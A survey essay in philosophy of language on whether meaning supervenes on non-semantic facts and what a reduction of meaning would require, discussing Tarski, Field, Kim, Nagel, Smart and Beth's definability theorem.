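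An objector may say that the word's meaning, not its sound, causes the magical effect. Child answers that in this context making the sound and uttering the word are the same action, so the effect cannot be due to one rather than the other. This is questionable, because an event can have an effect owing to one of its features and not another. A brick, for example, breaks a window because of its weight, not its colour. But Child can answer the objection without this claim, because if Ruth made the sound "cat" now, her listener would turn into a unicorn in one world and not in the other, whichever feature of the event was responsible.

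The reply does require dispositions in the base, and perhaps brute ones. Child defends this with an example developed from Wittgenstein. Two people look at the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and each says "Now I can go on", but when they try, neither can. One of them could have gone on at the moment she spoke, and the other only thought she could. The first was then disposed, other things being equal, to write 41, 55, 71, and the second was not. Child allows that there might be no difference in their brains to account for this. Understanding would then not supervene on the state of the brain, but it would still supervene on non-semantic facts, since a disposition to write certain numerals is a non-semantic fact.

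### Jack and Twin Jack

The third case involves haecceities. A haecceity is the property of being one particular individual, such as the property of being Jack. Imagine a world that differs from ours only in that Twin Jack takes Jack's place. He looks like Jack, lives the same life among the same people, and has the same name, but he is someone else. "Jack" refers to Jack in our world and to Twin Jack in the other. If we leave haecceities out of the base, the two worlds match in the base but differ in what "Jack" refers to.

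Gasparri replies that who someone is has nothing to do with meaning, so haecceities are non-semantic and belong in a base that includes everything non-semantic. The two worlds are then not duplicates. Kearns and Magidor anticipate this objection and say we may ignore haecceities because few believers in supervenience would count them among the facts that fix meaning. Gasparri considers this opportunistic. The example leaves haecceities out of the base because they supposedly make no difference to meaning, but only a haecceity makes the reference of "Jack" differ between the two worlds.

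Hattiangadi argues in *Semantic Supervenience and Haecceities* that adding haecceities to the base replaces one problem with another. If the base contains only purely qualitative properties, such as mass and height, the twins refute the thesis. If it also contains all non-semantic haecceities, the thesis is trivial. She considers two ways to avoid this dilemma, denying that haecceities exist and admitting only some of them to the base, and rejects both.

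The charge of triviality is clearly right about people in the same world. No two of them share a haecceity, so no two are alike in the base, and the thesis doesn't settle whether speakers with the same training mean the same. But the thesis does constrain how worlds can differ, since it rules out a world that contains the same individuals as ours, each with the same non-semantic properties, in which Ruth means quaddition instead of addition. It would be completely empty only if the base also included something like the property of inhabiting this very world. Still, a reductionist wants to know what makes Ruth mean addition, besides her being Ruth, and a thesis with haecceities in the base offers little help.

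Another reply, suggested by the definition in terms of mappings, is to leave haecceities out of both the semantic and the physical facts. A mapping can pair Jack with Twin Jack and everything else with its counterpart. "Jack" refers to Jack in one world and to Twin Jack in the other, so the mapping preserves the relation of referring. It fails to preserve only the property of referring to Jack in particular, which involves a haecceity. A theory of reference is meant to explain the relation, so a reductionist could settle for the claim that the relation supervenes.

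This reply works for Jack, but it faces a problem with perfectly symmetrical cases. Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference* (2012), imagine two exactly similar spheres in the same place, and ask us to call one of them "A". If a speaker in such a world manages to do this, the mapping that swaps the spheres and leaves everything else alone preserves every qualitative property and relation, but not the reference of "A". One could answer that the speaker has failed to name anything, but Breckenridge and Magidor find that answer less tempting in mathematics. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has two solutions, i and −i, and they hold that the two share all their qualitative properties. Even so, mathematicians seem to say many true things using the name "i".

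### What arbitrary reference would offer

The spheres illustrate the general thesis that we can fix the reference of an expression arbitrarily. If Jill says "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", then according to Breckenridge and Magidor, "Pierre" refers to a particular, real Frenchman, although nobody can know which. The name might refer to Jacques Chirac in one world and to Nicolas Sarkozy in another that is identical in all non-semantic respects. Both men exist in both worlds, so adding haecceities to the base does not remove the difference. Breckenridge and Magidor accept that they must reject supervenience, and rely on Kearns and Magidor's independent case against it.

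Breckenridge and Magidor hope, first, to explain a very common kind of reasoning. A mathematician says "let ABC be an arbitrary triangle", proves something about ABC, and concludes that it holds of all triangles. Some philosophers treat "ABC" as a meaningless symbol that is useful in calculation, and others treat it as a variable governed by a hidden "every" or "some". Kit Fine takes it to name a special arbitrary object. Breckenridge and Magidor think it names an ordinary triangle. On their view, the proof generalizes because we don't know which triangle it is, and so can use only features that it shares with all the others. We don't know, they argue, because nothing non-semantic settles which triangle it is. Our ignorance is like not knowing how an undetermined coin toss will land, except that nothing happens later to settle which triangle "ABC" names.

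Breckenridge and Magidor also propose to treat vagueness as arbitrary reference. Timothy Williamson holds that "tall" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know. Many people find it hard to believe that our habits of speech could fix the boundary at one height rather than another a fraction of a millimetre away. Breckenridge and Magidor agree that our habits could not do this. They propose that those habits leave a range of acceptable boundaries, and that "tall" refers arbitrarily to one of the corresponding properties. Classical logic stays intact, and our ignorance has the same source as it does with "Pierre". They leave open how to deal with higher-order vagueness, which arises because the range itself seems to have no sharp edges.

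Some of this is compatible with supervenience. Breckenridge and Magidor mention a variant on which the reference of "Pierre" covaries with the non-semantic facts, but in a brute way that nobody can explain or know. They prefer their own version because contingent brute facts seem less objectionable to them than necessary ones. A philosopher who is surer of supervenience than of that preference could adopt the variant and keep much of the benefit, but she would still have to explain why the reference is unknowable.

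The account of reasoning is itself disputed. Haze, in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, points out that there are presumably objects nobody refers to, and that we seem able to reason about them by saying "let O be one of them". But if "O" then referred to one of them, somebody would be referring to it after all. Breckenridge himself has since rejected part of the account. In *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, he considers the step from "there are some p things" to "a is a p thing". He argues that "a" cannot refer to a p thing, and proposes that it refers to a supposedly p thing.

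Gasparri objects to inferring truth from usefulness. Decision theorists have learned much by treating people as ideally rational agents, but nobody concludes that people are ideally rational. Treating meaning as if it did not supervene might likewise simplify the theory of vagueness without showing what meaning is.

### Arguments in favour of supervenience

Rejecting the counterexamples does not establish supervenience, and Child accepts that its defenders need a positive argument. A familiar one appeals to causation. "Turn right" makes a driver turn right partly because of what it means. If every event has a complete non-semantic cause, and the effects of meaning don't have two independent sufficient causes, then meaning must supervene on the non-semantic. Child thinks this argument is useless against Kearns and Magidor, because anyone who believes in semantic ghosts or magical words already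 denies that every event has a complete non-semantic cause.

One of Gasparri's three other arguments is the argument from identity. Suppose two worlds have the same microphysics, individuals, laws, history, behaviour and everything else non-semantic. Gasparri says they are one world, and a world cannot differ from itself in meaning. He sees that this may look circular and replies that his opponents now have to explain how the worlds could be distinct. But they can answer that the worlds differ in their semantic facts. Unless we assume that semantic facts are nothing over and above the non-semantic facts, a match in all the non-semantic facts doesn't guarantee that there is only one world.

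In the argument from control, all English speakers assemble and vote unanimously that "wombat" will denote platypuses and "platypus" will denote wombats. They revise the dictionaries and speak accordingly from then on. Surely they have changed what the words mean. But if supervenience fails, there may be worlds with the same vote and the same subsequent speech in which "wombat" still denotes wombats. Gasparri concludes that we could no longer be confident that speakers have reliable control over meaning. He has all speakers vote because some theories of meaning leave individuals very little control. He returns to this problem in *Meaning change you can make* (2024) and finds difficulties in the main responses to it.

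One might answer that laws of nature ensure that the vote changes meaning in our world. Gasparri replies that laws are non-semantic facts, so the recalcitrant worlds share them. That is true of the laws of physics, but the special laws posited by a dualist about meaning are plausibly semantic facts themselves, so worlds that match ours only in non-semantic respects need not share them. The dualist can then say that the vote reliably changes meaning under our laws, just as a light switch reliably works even though it would do nothing under different laws.

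The argument from knowledge uses a language called Zenglish. Its speakers behave exactly as we do and insist that "triangle" refers to triangles, but their words have no semantic properties. Gasparri argues that if meaning did not supervene, there could be a world like ours except that people spoke Zenglish. We would expect an ideal reasoner who knows every non-semantic fact to be able to work out what English words mean, since children learn a language by observing sounds and behaviour. But she would have the same evidence in the Zenglish world, so she could not reach the right answer in both worlds. If she can't tell the languages apart, it is hard to see how we know that we are speaking English. Each of us can rule out being a zombie by noticing that we are having an experience, but Gasparri thinks that nothing comparable assures us that our words have meaning.

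A critic can reply that children learn by going beyond their evidence, not by deduction, as does everyone who expects the sun to rise, and that they can have knowledge even though they could be wrong. The dualist can add that, under her laws, the same kind of use always goes with the same kind of meaning. This reply is harder for Breckenridge and Magidor to give, because they hold that we cannot know what "Pierre" refers to because nothing non-semantic settles it. They need to explain why we are not also ignorant of what "triangle" refers to. The natural explanation is that use narrows the candidates, sometimes to one, and that reference is arbitrary only among those that remain. But most everyday predicates are as vague as "tall", so use would seldom narrow the candidates to one.

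## What a reduction requires

Suppose that meaning supervenes on the physical facts, so that no physical duplicate of our world contains a Ruth who means quaddition by "plus". A reductionist still has to show that Ruth's meaning addition is part of the physical facts, and philosophers disagree about what would show this. The main proposals are to translate the sentence "x means addition by 'plus'" into physical vocabulary, to derive semantic theory from physical theory, to identify semantic properties with physical properties, and to describe the causal role of meaning and identify what plays that role.

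A history of Ruth's arithmetic lessons would explain how she came to mean addition, but it would not complete any of these tasks. Someone else might have learned the word differently, and we would still want to know what the two have in common. Gilaitis (2017), in *The Possibilities of Semantic Naturalism*, distinguishes explanations of what enables a phenomenon from constitutive accounts, which specify its nature. A theory of what meaning is must be constitutive. According to Gilaitis, most naturalists also expect it to be reductive and to use the terms of some natural science.

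### Translation

On the most demanding proposal, a reduction requires a sentence in physical vocabulary that means the same as "Ruth means addition by 'plus'". In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel hoped to translate all of psychology this way. A successful translation would leave nothing to explain about why the semantic fact and the physical fact go together, just as there is nothing to explain about why all vixens are female.

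A first attempt might be: "When anyone makes the sound 'What is x plus y?' near Ruth, she utters the numeral for the sum." But Ruth may be tired or joking, or may not have heard. We could add that she utters the right numeral *if she understands the question and is trying to answer it correctly*. The sentence is now more plausible, but understanding and trying are states that are about something, so we have put back the kind of fact we were supposed to be translating. (Even "numeral for the sum" is a semantic description, though we could replace it with a description of the sounds.)

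Roderick Chisholm argued in "Sentences about Believing" (1955) that attempts to explain intentional words such as "expects" in non-intentional terms keep bringing in other intentional words. One of his targets was the behaviourist idea that to expect something is to be in a bodily state that the thing would fulfil and its absence would disrupt. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, his bodily state is not fulfilled, although what he expected has happened. If he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, the state is fulfilled, although what he expected has not happened. The obvious repair is to say that the state is fulfilled when Jones *takes* someone to be his aunt, but "takes" is also an intentional word. Chisholm concluded that we can describe everything non-psychological without such words but cannot describe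 thinking without them.

Turning from thoughts to language does not help. If we define believing that it is raining as a disposition to assent to some sentence that means that it is raining, the definition still uses a semantic term, "means", which plays the same role as "takes" in the story of the aunt.

Chisholm's case is strong evidence but not a proof, since the failure of every translation so far does not rule out a better one. More importantly, it counts only against translation. We also cannot translate "there is water in the glass" into a sentence about hydrogen and oxygen with the same meaning, but nobody infers from this that water is something over and above H2O.

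### Derivation with bridge laws

In Ernest Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961), reducing one theory to another means deriving the first theory's laws from the second's. The two theories usually have different vocabularies, so the derivation needs bridge laws to connect their terms. The connected terms need not have the same meaning.

The standard example is the gas law. For an ideal gas of N molecules in a volume V, the mechanics of moving particles gives the pressure P in terms of the average kinetic energy E of a molecule:

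PV = (2/3)NE.

The law we want to derive, in which k is a constant and T is temperature, is

PV = NkT.

We cannot derive this from mechanics until we connect temperature with something mechanical. The bridge law E = (3/2)kT makes that connection, and substituting it into the first equation gives the second. Nagel allowed that a bridge law might be true because of what its terms mean, a convention, or a factual discovery.

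Nagel's account has had many critics, but Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, largely endorses it and cites several other recent defenders. He takes reduction to be essentially deduction using suitable definitions or bridge principles. He doubts that "reduction" has a single best meaning, and prefers this one partly because it is precise and does not require him to settle first what an explanation is.

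To apply the account to Ruth we need some semantic generalizations to derive. One candidate is that people who mean addition by "plus" usually answer sums correctly. We also need a bridge law, such as:

For any x, x means addition by "plus" if and only if x is B.

Here B stands for some physical condition, which may include a speaker's community and surroundings as well as her body. Francescotti (1998), in *The Non-Reductionist's Troubles with Supervenience*, mentions the common objection that non-reductive physicalists wrongly assume the bridge law must be a biconditional, with "if and only if".

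Which bridge laws a reduction needs depends on what we want to derive. If Ruth is in physical condition B, the one-way law "whoever is in B means addition" is enough to derive that she means addition, even if other speakers mean addition without being in B. But to derive the generalization that people who mean addition are likely to give correct answers, we need a law in the other direction, from meaning addition to a physical condition that makes correct answers likely. If people can mean addition in several physically different ways, we need a complete list of them. The bridge law then becomes a biconditional: x means addition if and only if x is in B1 or B2 or B3, and so on.

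Philosophers also disagree about whether bridge laws may be contingent. The dualist described earlier, who believes in special laws of nature for meaning, can use those laws as bridge laws to derive Ruth's meaning from her physical condition. If this counted as a reduction, dualists would be reductionists, so Melnyk (1999), in *Supercalifragilisticexpialidocious*, requires bridge laws to be at least non-contingent. He rejects the stronger requirement, which he finds in a paper by Cynthia Macdonald, that they be true in virtue of meaning. A statement that one property is the same as another can be necessary even though we have to discover it empirically.

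Necessity is still not enough for a reduction, because another dualist holds that physical facts necessitate semantic facts in every possible world but are wholly distinct from them. She accepts that the bridge laws are necessary but denies that they are identities.

### Identity without translation

J. J. C. Smart gave the best-known defence of identity without translation in "Sensations and Brain Processes" (1959). He argued that sensations are brain processes in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. One objection was that an uneducated person can talk about sensations without knowing anything about the brain. Smart replied that such a person can also talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity. "Lightning" and "electrical discharge" differ in meaning, and it took research to discover that they describe the same thing.

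Smart insisted that sensations are identical to brain processes because he did not want them to be extra items that merely accompany those processes. He observed that we can correlate footprints with burglars, but we cannot correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. If sensations were only correlated with brain processes, we would need basic laws connecting the two, unlike any other laws in science. Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between identity and perfect correlation, and he argued for identity on grounds of simplicity.

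A reductionist who follows Smart says that meaning addition by "plus" is the property of being B. This need not be obvious to anyone who understands the word "means", but if it is true, it explains why the bridge law is not contingent, since nothing can have a property without having that very property. Smart thought his identities were contingent, but since Kripke's work in the 1970s most philosophers have taken statements such as "water is H2O" to be necessary.

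Coextension is necessary for identity. The non-reductive physicalists Francescotti describes therefore argue that if no biconditional law connects mental with physical properties, the properties are not identical. But coextension is not sufficient, and it is hard to say what else we should look for. Fumerton, in a review of *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, a collection of Hartry Field's papers, remarks that neurophysiologists use both everyday mental vocabulary and technical terms, but that this gives them no special competence to judge whether properties are identical. Chemists could support the identification of water with H2O by pointing out that the structure of H2O explains what water does, including how it freezes and dissolves salt. Identifying a physical condition B with meaning addition would be justified in a similar way if B explained why Ruth says "125" and why "5" would have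 been a mistake.

Smart also considered an objection he credited to Max Black. To discover that a sensation is a brain process, we must already have had some way of picking out the sensation, perhaps by a nonphysical property. Smart answered with what he called topic-neutral descriptions. To report an orange after-image is roughly to say that something is going on in me like what goes on when I am awake with my eyes open and there is a well-lit orange in front of me. This description leaves open whether what is going on is physical. A similar approach to meaning would describe Ruth's state by what it does, without using semantic or physical terms for the state itself.

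### Functional reduction

Jaegwon Kim developed this idea into a model of reduction, notably in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). His stock example is the gene, and the reduction has three steps:

1. Define the property by a causal role. To be a gene is to be something that transmits inherited characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find what fills the role. In organisms on Earth, stretches of DNA do.
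3. Explain how it fills the role. Molecular biologists explain how cells copy DNA and use it to make proteins.

Once we have all three, we do not need a bridge law to connect genes with DNA. If a gene is whatever does a certain job, and we can see how DNA does that job, we can work out that an organism with such DNA has genes. Kim regarded this as an advantage over Nagel's model, in which the bridge laws may be unexplained.

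For Ruth, the first step is a definition of this form: x means addition by "plus" if and only if x is in some state that plays role R. A crude R might be the role of producing the sound "a hundred and twenty-five" in response to the sound "sixty-eight plus fifty-seven", and so on for other sums. In the second step, neuroscientists would find the state of Ruth's brain that plays R, and in the third they would explain how her neurons produce the one sound in response to the other. A creature with a different sort of brain could also mean addition if it had some other state that played the same role.

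Things without minds have functional properties too. Francescotti compares functional properties with density, which depends on how a thing's atoms are arranged and bonded, not on which atoms they are. In his terms, Ruth's property is second-order. It is the property of having *some* events in her that stand in the right causal relations to each other, to what she hears and to what she does.

Most of the difficulty in Ruth's case lies in the first step. The description of R must not mention meaning, or the reduction is circular. This requirement is a milder form of Chisholm's challenge, because the definition has to mention only a role, not the neurons that play it. The role must also be specific enough to distinguish addition from quaddition, and if the trees in Putnam's story of the elms matter to meaning, it must include relations to things outside the head. Kim was fairly optimistic about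 defining beliefs and other intentional states functionally, but he thought the felt quality of experience would resist such a definition.

Kim treats the first step as working out what our concept involves. Melnyk, who also favours explanation by functional roles, thinks we may need empirical work to discover which functional property a mental property is. On his view, we can explain mental laws completely by combining physical premises with statements that identify mental properties with functional ones. These statements are necessarily true but can't be known by reasoning alone. This view doesn't require a definition, but it must again explain how we establish an identity. Melnyk also notes that a brain state plays the functional role in any possible world in which it exists *and our laws of physics hold*. The same neurons might do something else under other laws, so the physical base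 must include the laws.

### Tarski's definition and the valence of potassium

The four proposals are easier to assess against an actual attempt at reduction. In the early 1930s, many scientifically minded philosophers considered the notion of truth disreputable. Then Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for certain languages without using any undefined semantic terms, which he thought brought semantics into harmony with physicalism. Karl Popper wrote that, thanks to Tarski, he no longer hesitated to speak of truth and falsity. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argues that Tarski had reduced truth only to other semantic notions.

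Field presents two versions of Tarski's theory, which he calls T1 and T2. Both are for a simple language with names, predicates, function symbols such as "father of", and words for "not", "and" and "every". In T1, Field uses semantic terms openly:

- A name denotes what it denotes.
- A function symbol followed by a term denotes a if and only if the term denotes some b, and the pair (a, b) fulfils the function symbol. (The pair of John Adams and John Quincy Adams fulfils "father of".)
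- A predicate followed by a term is true if and only if the term denotes something to which the predicate applies.
- The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both of its parts are true.

"Every" needs another device, because the "x" in "every x is mortal" doesn't name anything. Tarski treats variables as temporary names. He assigns an object to each variable and defines truth relative to an assignment. "Every x is mortal" is true relative to an assignment if and only if "x is mortal" is true relative to every assignment that differs from the first at most in the object it gives to "x". The choice of initial assignment doesn't affect whether a complete sentence is true, so we can call the sentence true if it is true relative to some assignment or, equivalently, to all of them.

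These few rules yield the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences from facts about individual words, which Field calls facts of *primitive denotation*. We can extend the rules to "plus", which takes two terms. Ruth's phrase "68 plus 57" denotes 125 if "68" denotes 68, "57" denotes 57, and the triple (125, 68, 57) fulfils "plus". If she meant quaddition, the triple (5, 68, 57) would fulfil it instead. T1 does not explain what makes one triple fulfil her word rather than the other.

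In T2, the version Tarski actually gave, he eliminates the remaining semantic terms by translating each word of the language into the language of the definition. For example, we write "a is b plus c" instead of "the triple (a, b, c) fulfils 'plus'", and "Germany" instead of "what 'Deutschland' denotes". The definition is correct only if each word and its translation refer to the same things. Field does not regard this as cheating, because although Tarski relies on sameness of reference to construct the definition, the definition itself does not contain that notion.

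What Field objects to is the resulting account of denotation, which for German names comes to this:

A name N denotes an object a if and only if N is "Frankreich" and a is France, or N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany, or ...

He compares it with a definition of valence, a whole number that represents how a chemical element combines with others:

An element E has valence n if and only if n is +1 and E is potassium, or n is −2 and E is sulphur, and so on through all the elements.

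A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have completed this list correctly for every element without using the word "valence" on its right-hand side. But the list would not have shown what potassium has in common with other elements of valence +1. According to Field, if chemists had never found anything better, they would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism. In the early twentieth century, scientists discovered the structural properties of atoms that determine valence. A potassium atom has a single outer electron, which it easily loses, while a sulphur atom has room in its outer shell for two more. This account also covers elements that nobody has yet made, whereas the list needs a new entry for each one.

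Field defends comparing Tarski's intricate theory with a list by arguing that everything interesting in T2 is already in T1. Chemists also assign valences to groups of atoms. Oxygen has −2 and hydrogen +1, so the group OH has −1. A rule for calculating the valence of any group from its structure and the valences of its elements would be informative, but replacing the words "the valence of oxygen" with "−2" would not make it more informative. T2 differs from T1 by the same kind of replacement. T2 together with Tarski's lists for names, predicates and function symbols is logically equivalent to T1 together with those lists, so T2 can be more interesting than T1 only if the lists are interesting.

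Field adds that, by Tarski's standard, one could show that witchcraft is compatible with physicalism, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells, because we could define "casts a spell on" by listing all the pairs of witches and victims.

A list that matched denotation in every possible world, and not just in the actual one, could still fail to explain it. Tarski's definition matches it only in the actual world. "Deutschland" could have been a name for France, and Field points out that the definition does not let us eliminate "denote" from sentences about what would then have been the case. But the chemical list holds in every world with our laws of nature, since under those laws potassium could not have had a different valence, and it still explains nothing. We can even imagine an enormous list that pairs every complete physical description of a speaker and her world with what she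 means by "plus". If meaning supervenes on the physical, some such list is correct in every possible world. Someone who had it could look up what Ruth means but would not learn why she means that.

Field admits that he cannot state precisely what more a reduction requires. Coextension is not enough, though requiring sameness of meaning would be too strict. Even exact coextension may not be necessary, because valence is only approximately reducible to physics. For names, he wants a theory of how they come to be attached to things, perhaps through causal connections of the kind Kripke described. He does not expect philosophers to find such a theory by reflection alone, and thinks psychology and neurophysiology will probably be relevant.

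### Replies to Field

Scott Soames, in "What Is a Theory of Truth?" (1984), and Robert Stalnaker, in a book of the same year, objected that Field had been too lenient with Tarski. Field complained that the entries for names merely pair words with objects, but he did not object to the clauses for "not" and "and", which merely pair words with truth functions. Kripke's sceptic could raise the same doubt here. Suppose that "quand" works like "and" in sentences of fewer than a million words and makes all longer sentences false. Ruth's use of "and" fits both, so treating her word as conjunction, as T1 does, assumes a semantic fact about her. Koons (2003), in a review of *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, reports that Field later accepted the objection. Field first suggested assigning to each logical word the simplest truth function that makes our deductive practice valid. Koons replies that we would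 need to separate deductive from other inferences without relying on what the logical words mean, and to discount our errors. We would also need a reason to think that the simplest function is the one we mean.

The objection extends Field's criticism of Tarski, but another of Soames's points is more in Tarski's favour. If a language is the logician's abstract pairing of words with meanings, there is no physical fact to discover about why its words denote what they do. This seems a reasonable defence of Tarski's definition as mathematics, but instead of explaining why Ruth's word denotes what it does, we now have to explain why she counts as speaking one such language rather than another.

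A physicalist might also object that Field expects too general a theory. Perhaps each case of denotation has its own physical explanation, and these explanations have nothing interesting in common. That would be compatible with physicalism, and Field's chemical example does not rule it out, since chemists might have found a different mechanism behind each element's valence. But each case would still need an explanation, and the entry "N is 'Deutschland' and a is Germany" does not contain one.

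Field later withdrew the demand. In a postscript that Koons describes, Field holds that a physicalist should ask for a reduction only of properties that are supposed to cause or explain something, and that truth and reference do neither. By then he was a deflationist. Deflationists hold, roughly, that there is no more to truth than we can learn from statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The word "true" is useful because it lets us say "everything she told you is true" without repeating what she said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, Tarski was not a deflationist, since he used statements like the one about snow to test theories of truth and so allowed a theory to go beyond them.

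Koons suspects that truth and reference do help explain things. Field once argued that we need reference to describe expertise. Someone may be reliable about Bronze Age Greece and unreliable about everything else, which seems to mean that her beliefs tend to be true when they refer to Bronze Age Greece. Koons tries to describe reliability about Plato's teacher without mentioning reference, as a tendency to be right in beliefs one would express with the phrase "teacher of Plato". This description fails for an expert on the early life of Socrates who has no beliefs about Plato. Koons complains that Field never answers his own earlier argument.

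A deflationist may offer "'Grass is green' means that grass is green" as a conceptual truth. Those words could have meant something else, so Field adds the qualification "as I now understand it". Fumerton objects that the statement then amounts to little more than the claim that the sentence means that grass is green when it means that grass is green. The statement also concerns only the speaker's own words. To apply it to Ruth, we have to translate her "plus" as our "plus", and then we need to know why that is a better translation than "quus".

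Field has recommended full deflationism at least as a working hypothesis, because its failures would show where we need a stronger notion of truth. Heck (2005), in *Truth and disquotation*, rejects it even as a working hypothesis and argues that the ordinary word "true" does not work as deflationists suppose. According to *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, the deflationary notion can help those who want a more substantial theory. Knowing which sentences are true in the deflationist's sense helps to identify what needs explaining, as a correct list of valences did for physicists, though it will not explain why those sentences are true.

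Field's change of mind does not affect his argument about valence. Chemists use valence to explain how elements combine, so a list of valences still cannot replace an explanation of valence by atomic structure. He came to deny that truth and reference are like valence in this respect. A philosopher who thinks that Ruth says "125" partly because she means addition is using what Ruth means to explain what she says. Even by Field's later standard, that philosopher must either give a reduction of Ruth's meaning or argue that it needs none.

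### Which reductions have to explain

By the formal part of Nagel's account alone, the valence list would reduce valence, because we can derive that a sample's valence is +1 from the list and the premise that the sample is potassium. Nagel saw that one can deduce almost anything from suitably chosen premises, so he added informal conditions, including that the premises have independent support and lead to new discoveries. His full model therefore requires more than coextension, but its deductive part alone allows a reduction that explains nothing about why the bridge laws hold.

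Functional reduction differs because explanation is one of its steps. Even if a brain state correlated perfectly with meaning addition, we would still need to explain how that state plays the role that defines meaning addition.

Translation and identity are less straightforward. A correct translation leaves no connection to explain, because both sentences have the same meaning and state the same fact. But if the translation of "means addition" were a vast list of physical conditions, it would be hard to believe that this is what anyone means by the phrase. An identity does not need an explanation either. There is no reason why Cicero is Tully, and nobody has to find a mechanism that keeps water together with H2O. But a dualist can accept all the same correlations, so we need a reason to believe the identity statement. The best reason is usually that it helps to explain things that the correlations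 alone do not. For Ruth, those would include her getting sums right and, when she is tired, getting them wrong.

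## Whether supervenience guarantees a definition

David Lewis wrote in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that if supervenience fails, no translation can be correct and we may stop "Chisholming away" in search of one. If it holds, "some correct scheme must exist", though perhaps an infinitely complex one. Leuenberger takes a translation in this sense to match each predicate with another that is true of exactly the same things in every possible world, which doesn't require the two to have the same meaning. Even so, if supervenience guarantees a physical definition of "means addition", non-reductive physicalists have to explain why that definition is not a reduction.

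Lewis gave no argument and did not say which kind of supervenience he meant. In 1984 Jaegwon Kim gave an argument that covers strong supervenience, the kind that compares individuals across possible worlds.

### Kim's disjunction

Call the full list of base properties that a thing has and lacks its base profile. Suppose, unrealistically, that the base contains only two properties: C, having learned "plus" by counting pebbles, and D, being disposed to answer "125" on hearing "68 plus 57". A speaker then has one of four profiles:

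- C and D
- C and not D
- D and not C
- neither C nor D.

Suppose also that meaning addition strongly supervenes on C and D. We go through all the possible speakers who mean addition and write down their profiles. If we find "C and D" and "D and not C" but no others, we join them with "or":

x means addition by "plus" if and only if (x has C and D) or (x has D and not C).

This definition holds in every possible world. Anyone who means addition has one of the two profiles, because we listed the profile of everyone who does. Anyone with one of these profiles shares it with some possible speaker who means addition, and so, by strong supervenience, means addition too. The definition simplifies here to "x has D", since having C makes no difference, and longer disjunctions can sometimes be simplified too.

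There are sixteen ways to choose from four profiles (including all of them and none), so sixteen properties could supervene on C and D. With n independent base properties there are 2ⁿ profiles, so 300 properties give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If the base includes continuous quantities, such as mass and distance, there are infinitely many profiles, and the definition may need an infinite disjunction.

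Glanzberg (2018), in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, notes that infinite disjunction is crucial to Kim's argument. The infinity alone troubles some philosophers, but it tends not to trouble logicians, who have studied such operations in depth. The rule is clear, because an infinite disjunction is true if and only if at least one of its members is true. Nobody could write one out in full, but Kim's argument concerns what is definable in principle.

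A definition is a reduction only if the defined property counts as physical. Kim argued that it does, because physicists who combine their predicates with "and", "or" and "not" are still doing physics. They don't have to check at each step that the things the new predicate applies to resemble one another. Leuenberger accepts this for logical operations but not for mathematical ones. Using set theory, we can define the property of being a set whose only member is an electron, but that is hardly a physical property.

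Whether Kim's definition amounts to a reduction also depends on how finely we distinguish properties. In every possible world, the equilateral triangles are the equiangular triangles. Someone who still thinks that being equilateral and being equiangular are different properties can accept Kim's definition and hold that meaning addition is a different property from having one of the listed profiles. Kim's result therefore gives no argument against the dualist who believes in necessary connections. It challenges philosophers who accept supervenience and regard necessarily coextensive properties as identical, but still deny reduction.

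The result also depends on comparing speakers in different worlds. In *Note on Supervenience and Definability*, Humberstone (1998) works out what follows for theories in first-order logic (the standard logic of "every" and "some") if we compare only things in the same world. If F supervenes in this weaker way on a single predicate G, then in each model of the theory (each structure in which its axioms are true), either the Fs are the Gs, the Fs are the non-Gs, everything is F, or nothing is. But which of these holds can vary from model to model. Logicians call this piecewise definability, because the theory entails that one of several definitions is correct but may not entail any particular one.

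For example, suppose that, according to some theory, the Fs are either exactly the G₁s or exactly the G₂s. In a domain of three things, let a and b be G₁ and let a and c be G₂. Then F may apply to a and b, or to a and c, with no change in the base. Similarly, speakers in the two worlds have the same pattern of use but mean addition in the first and quaddition in the second. "Has that pattern of use" may define "means addition" in the first world, but not in the second.

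### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that seems to guarantee a finite definition. A theory about a queue might have three axioms: the people stand in a single line, one of them is a leader, and nobody stands in front of a leader. None of these axioms is a definition of "leader", but "leader" is *implicitly definable* from "in front of", meaning that any two models of the theory with the same people in the same order also have the same leader. It is *explicitly definable* as well, because a person is the leader if and only if nobody stands in front of that person.

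Beth's theorem is that any term implicitly definable in a first-order theory is explicitly definable in it by a finite formula. Van Benthem (2025) reports in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that Beth arrived at the theorem by reflecting on a method Alessandro Padoa had used to show that a term is not definable. The method is to find two models of the theory that match on all the other terms but differ on that one. Beth proved that such a pair exists whenever a term is not definable. A counterexample to supervenience has the same form, with worlds in place of models.

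We can derive the theorem from one that William Craig proved. If A entails B, then A also entails some formula that entails B and contains only vocabulary common to A and B. Let T be a theory in which the base terms implicitly define P, and let T\* be a copy of T with a new predicate P\* in place of P.

1. Since the base settles which things are P, the assumptions T, T\* and "a is P" together entail "a is P\*".
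2. A first-order proof uses only finitely many axioms, so we may treat T as a single sentence. Then T and "a is P" together entail "if T\*, then a is P\*".
3. The two sides of this entailment share only the base terms and the name "a". By Craig's theorem there is a formula φ(a) in those terms between them.
4. So T entails that if a is P, then φ(a). If we write P for P\* in the other half of the entailment, T also entails that if φ(a), then a is P. Hence φ defines P.

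Supervenience closely resembles implicit definability. By Beth's theorem, if physical vocabulary implicitly defines "means addition" in some first-order theory of physics and meaning, then a finite physical formula defines it explicitly. The theorem doesn't limit the formula's length. Butterfield uses this to question the common conviction that mental properties depend on physical properties but are not definable from them. He asks how anyone can be so sure that there is no such definition if we allow definitions a billion pages long.

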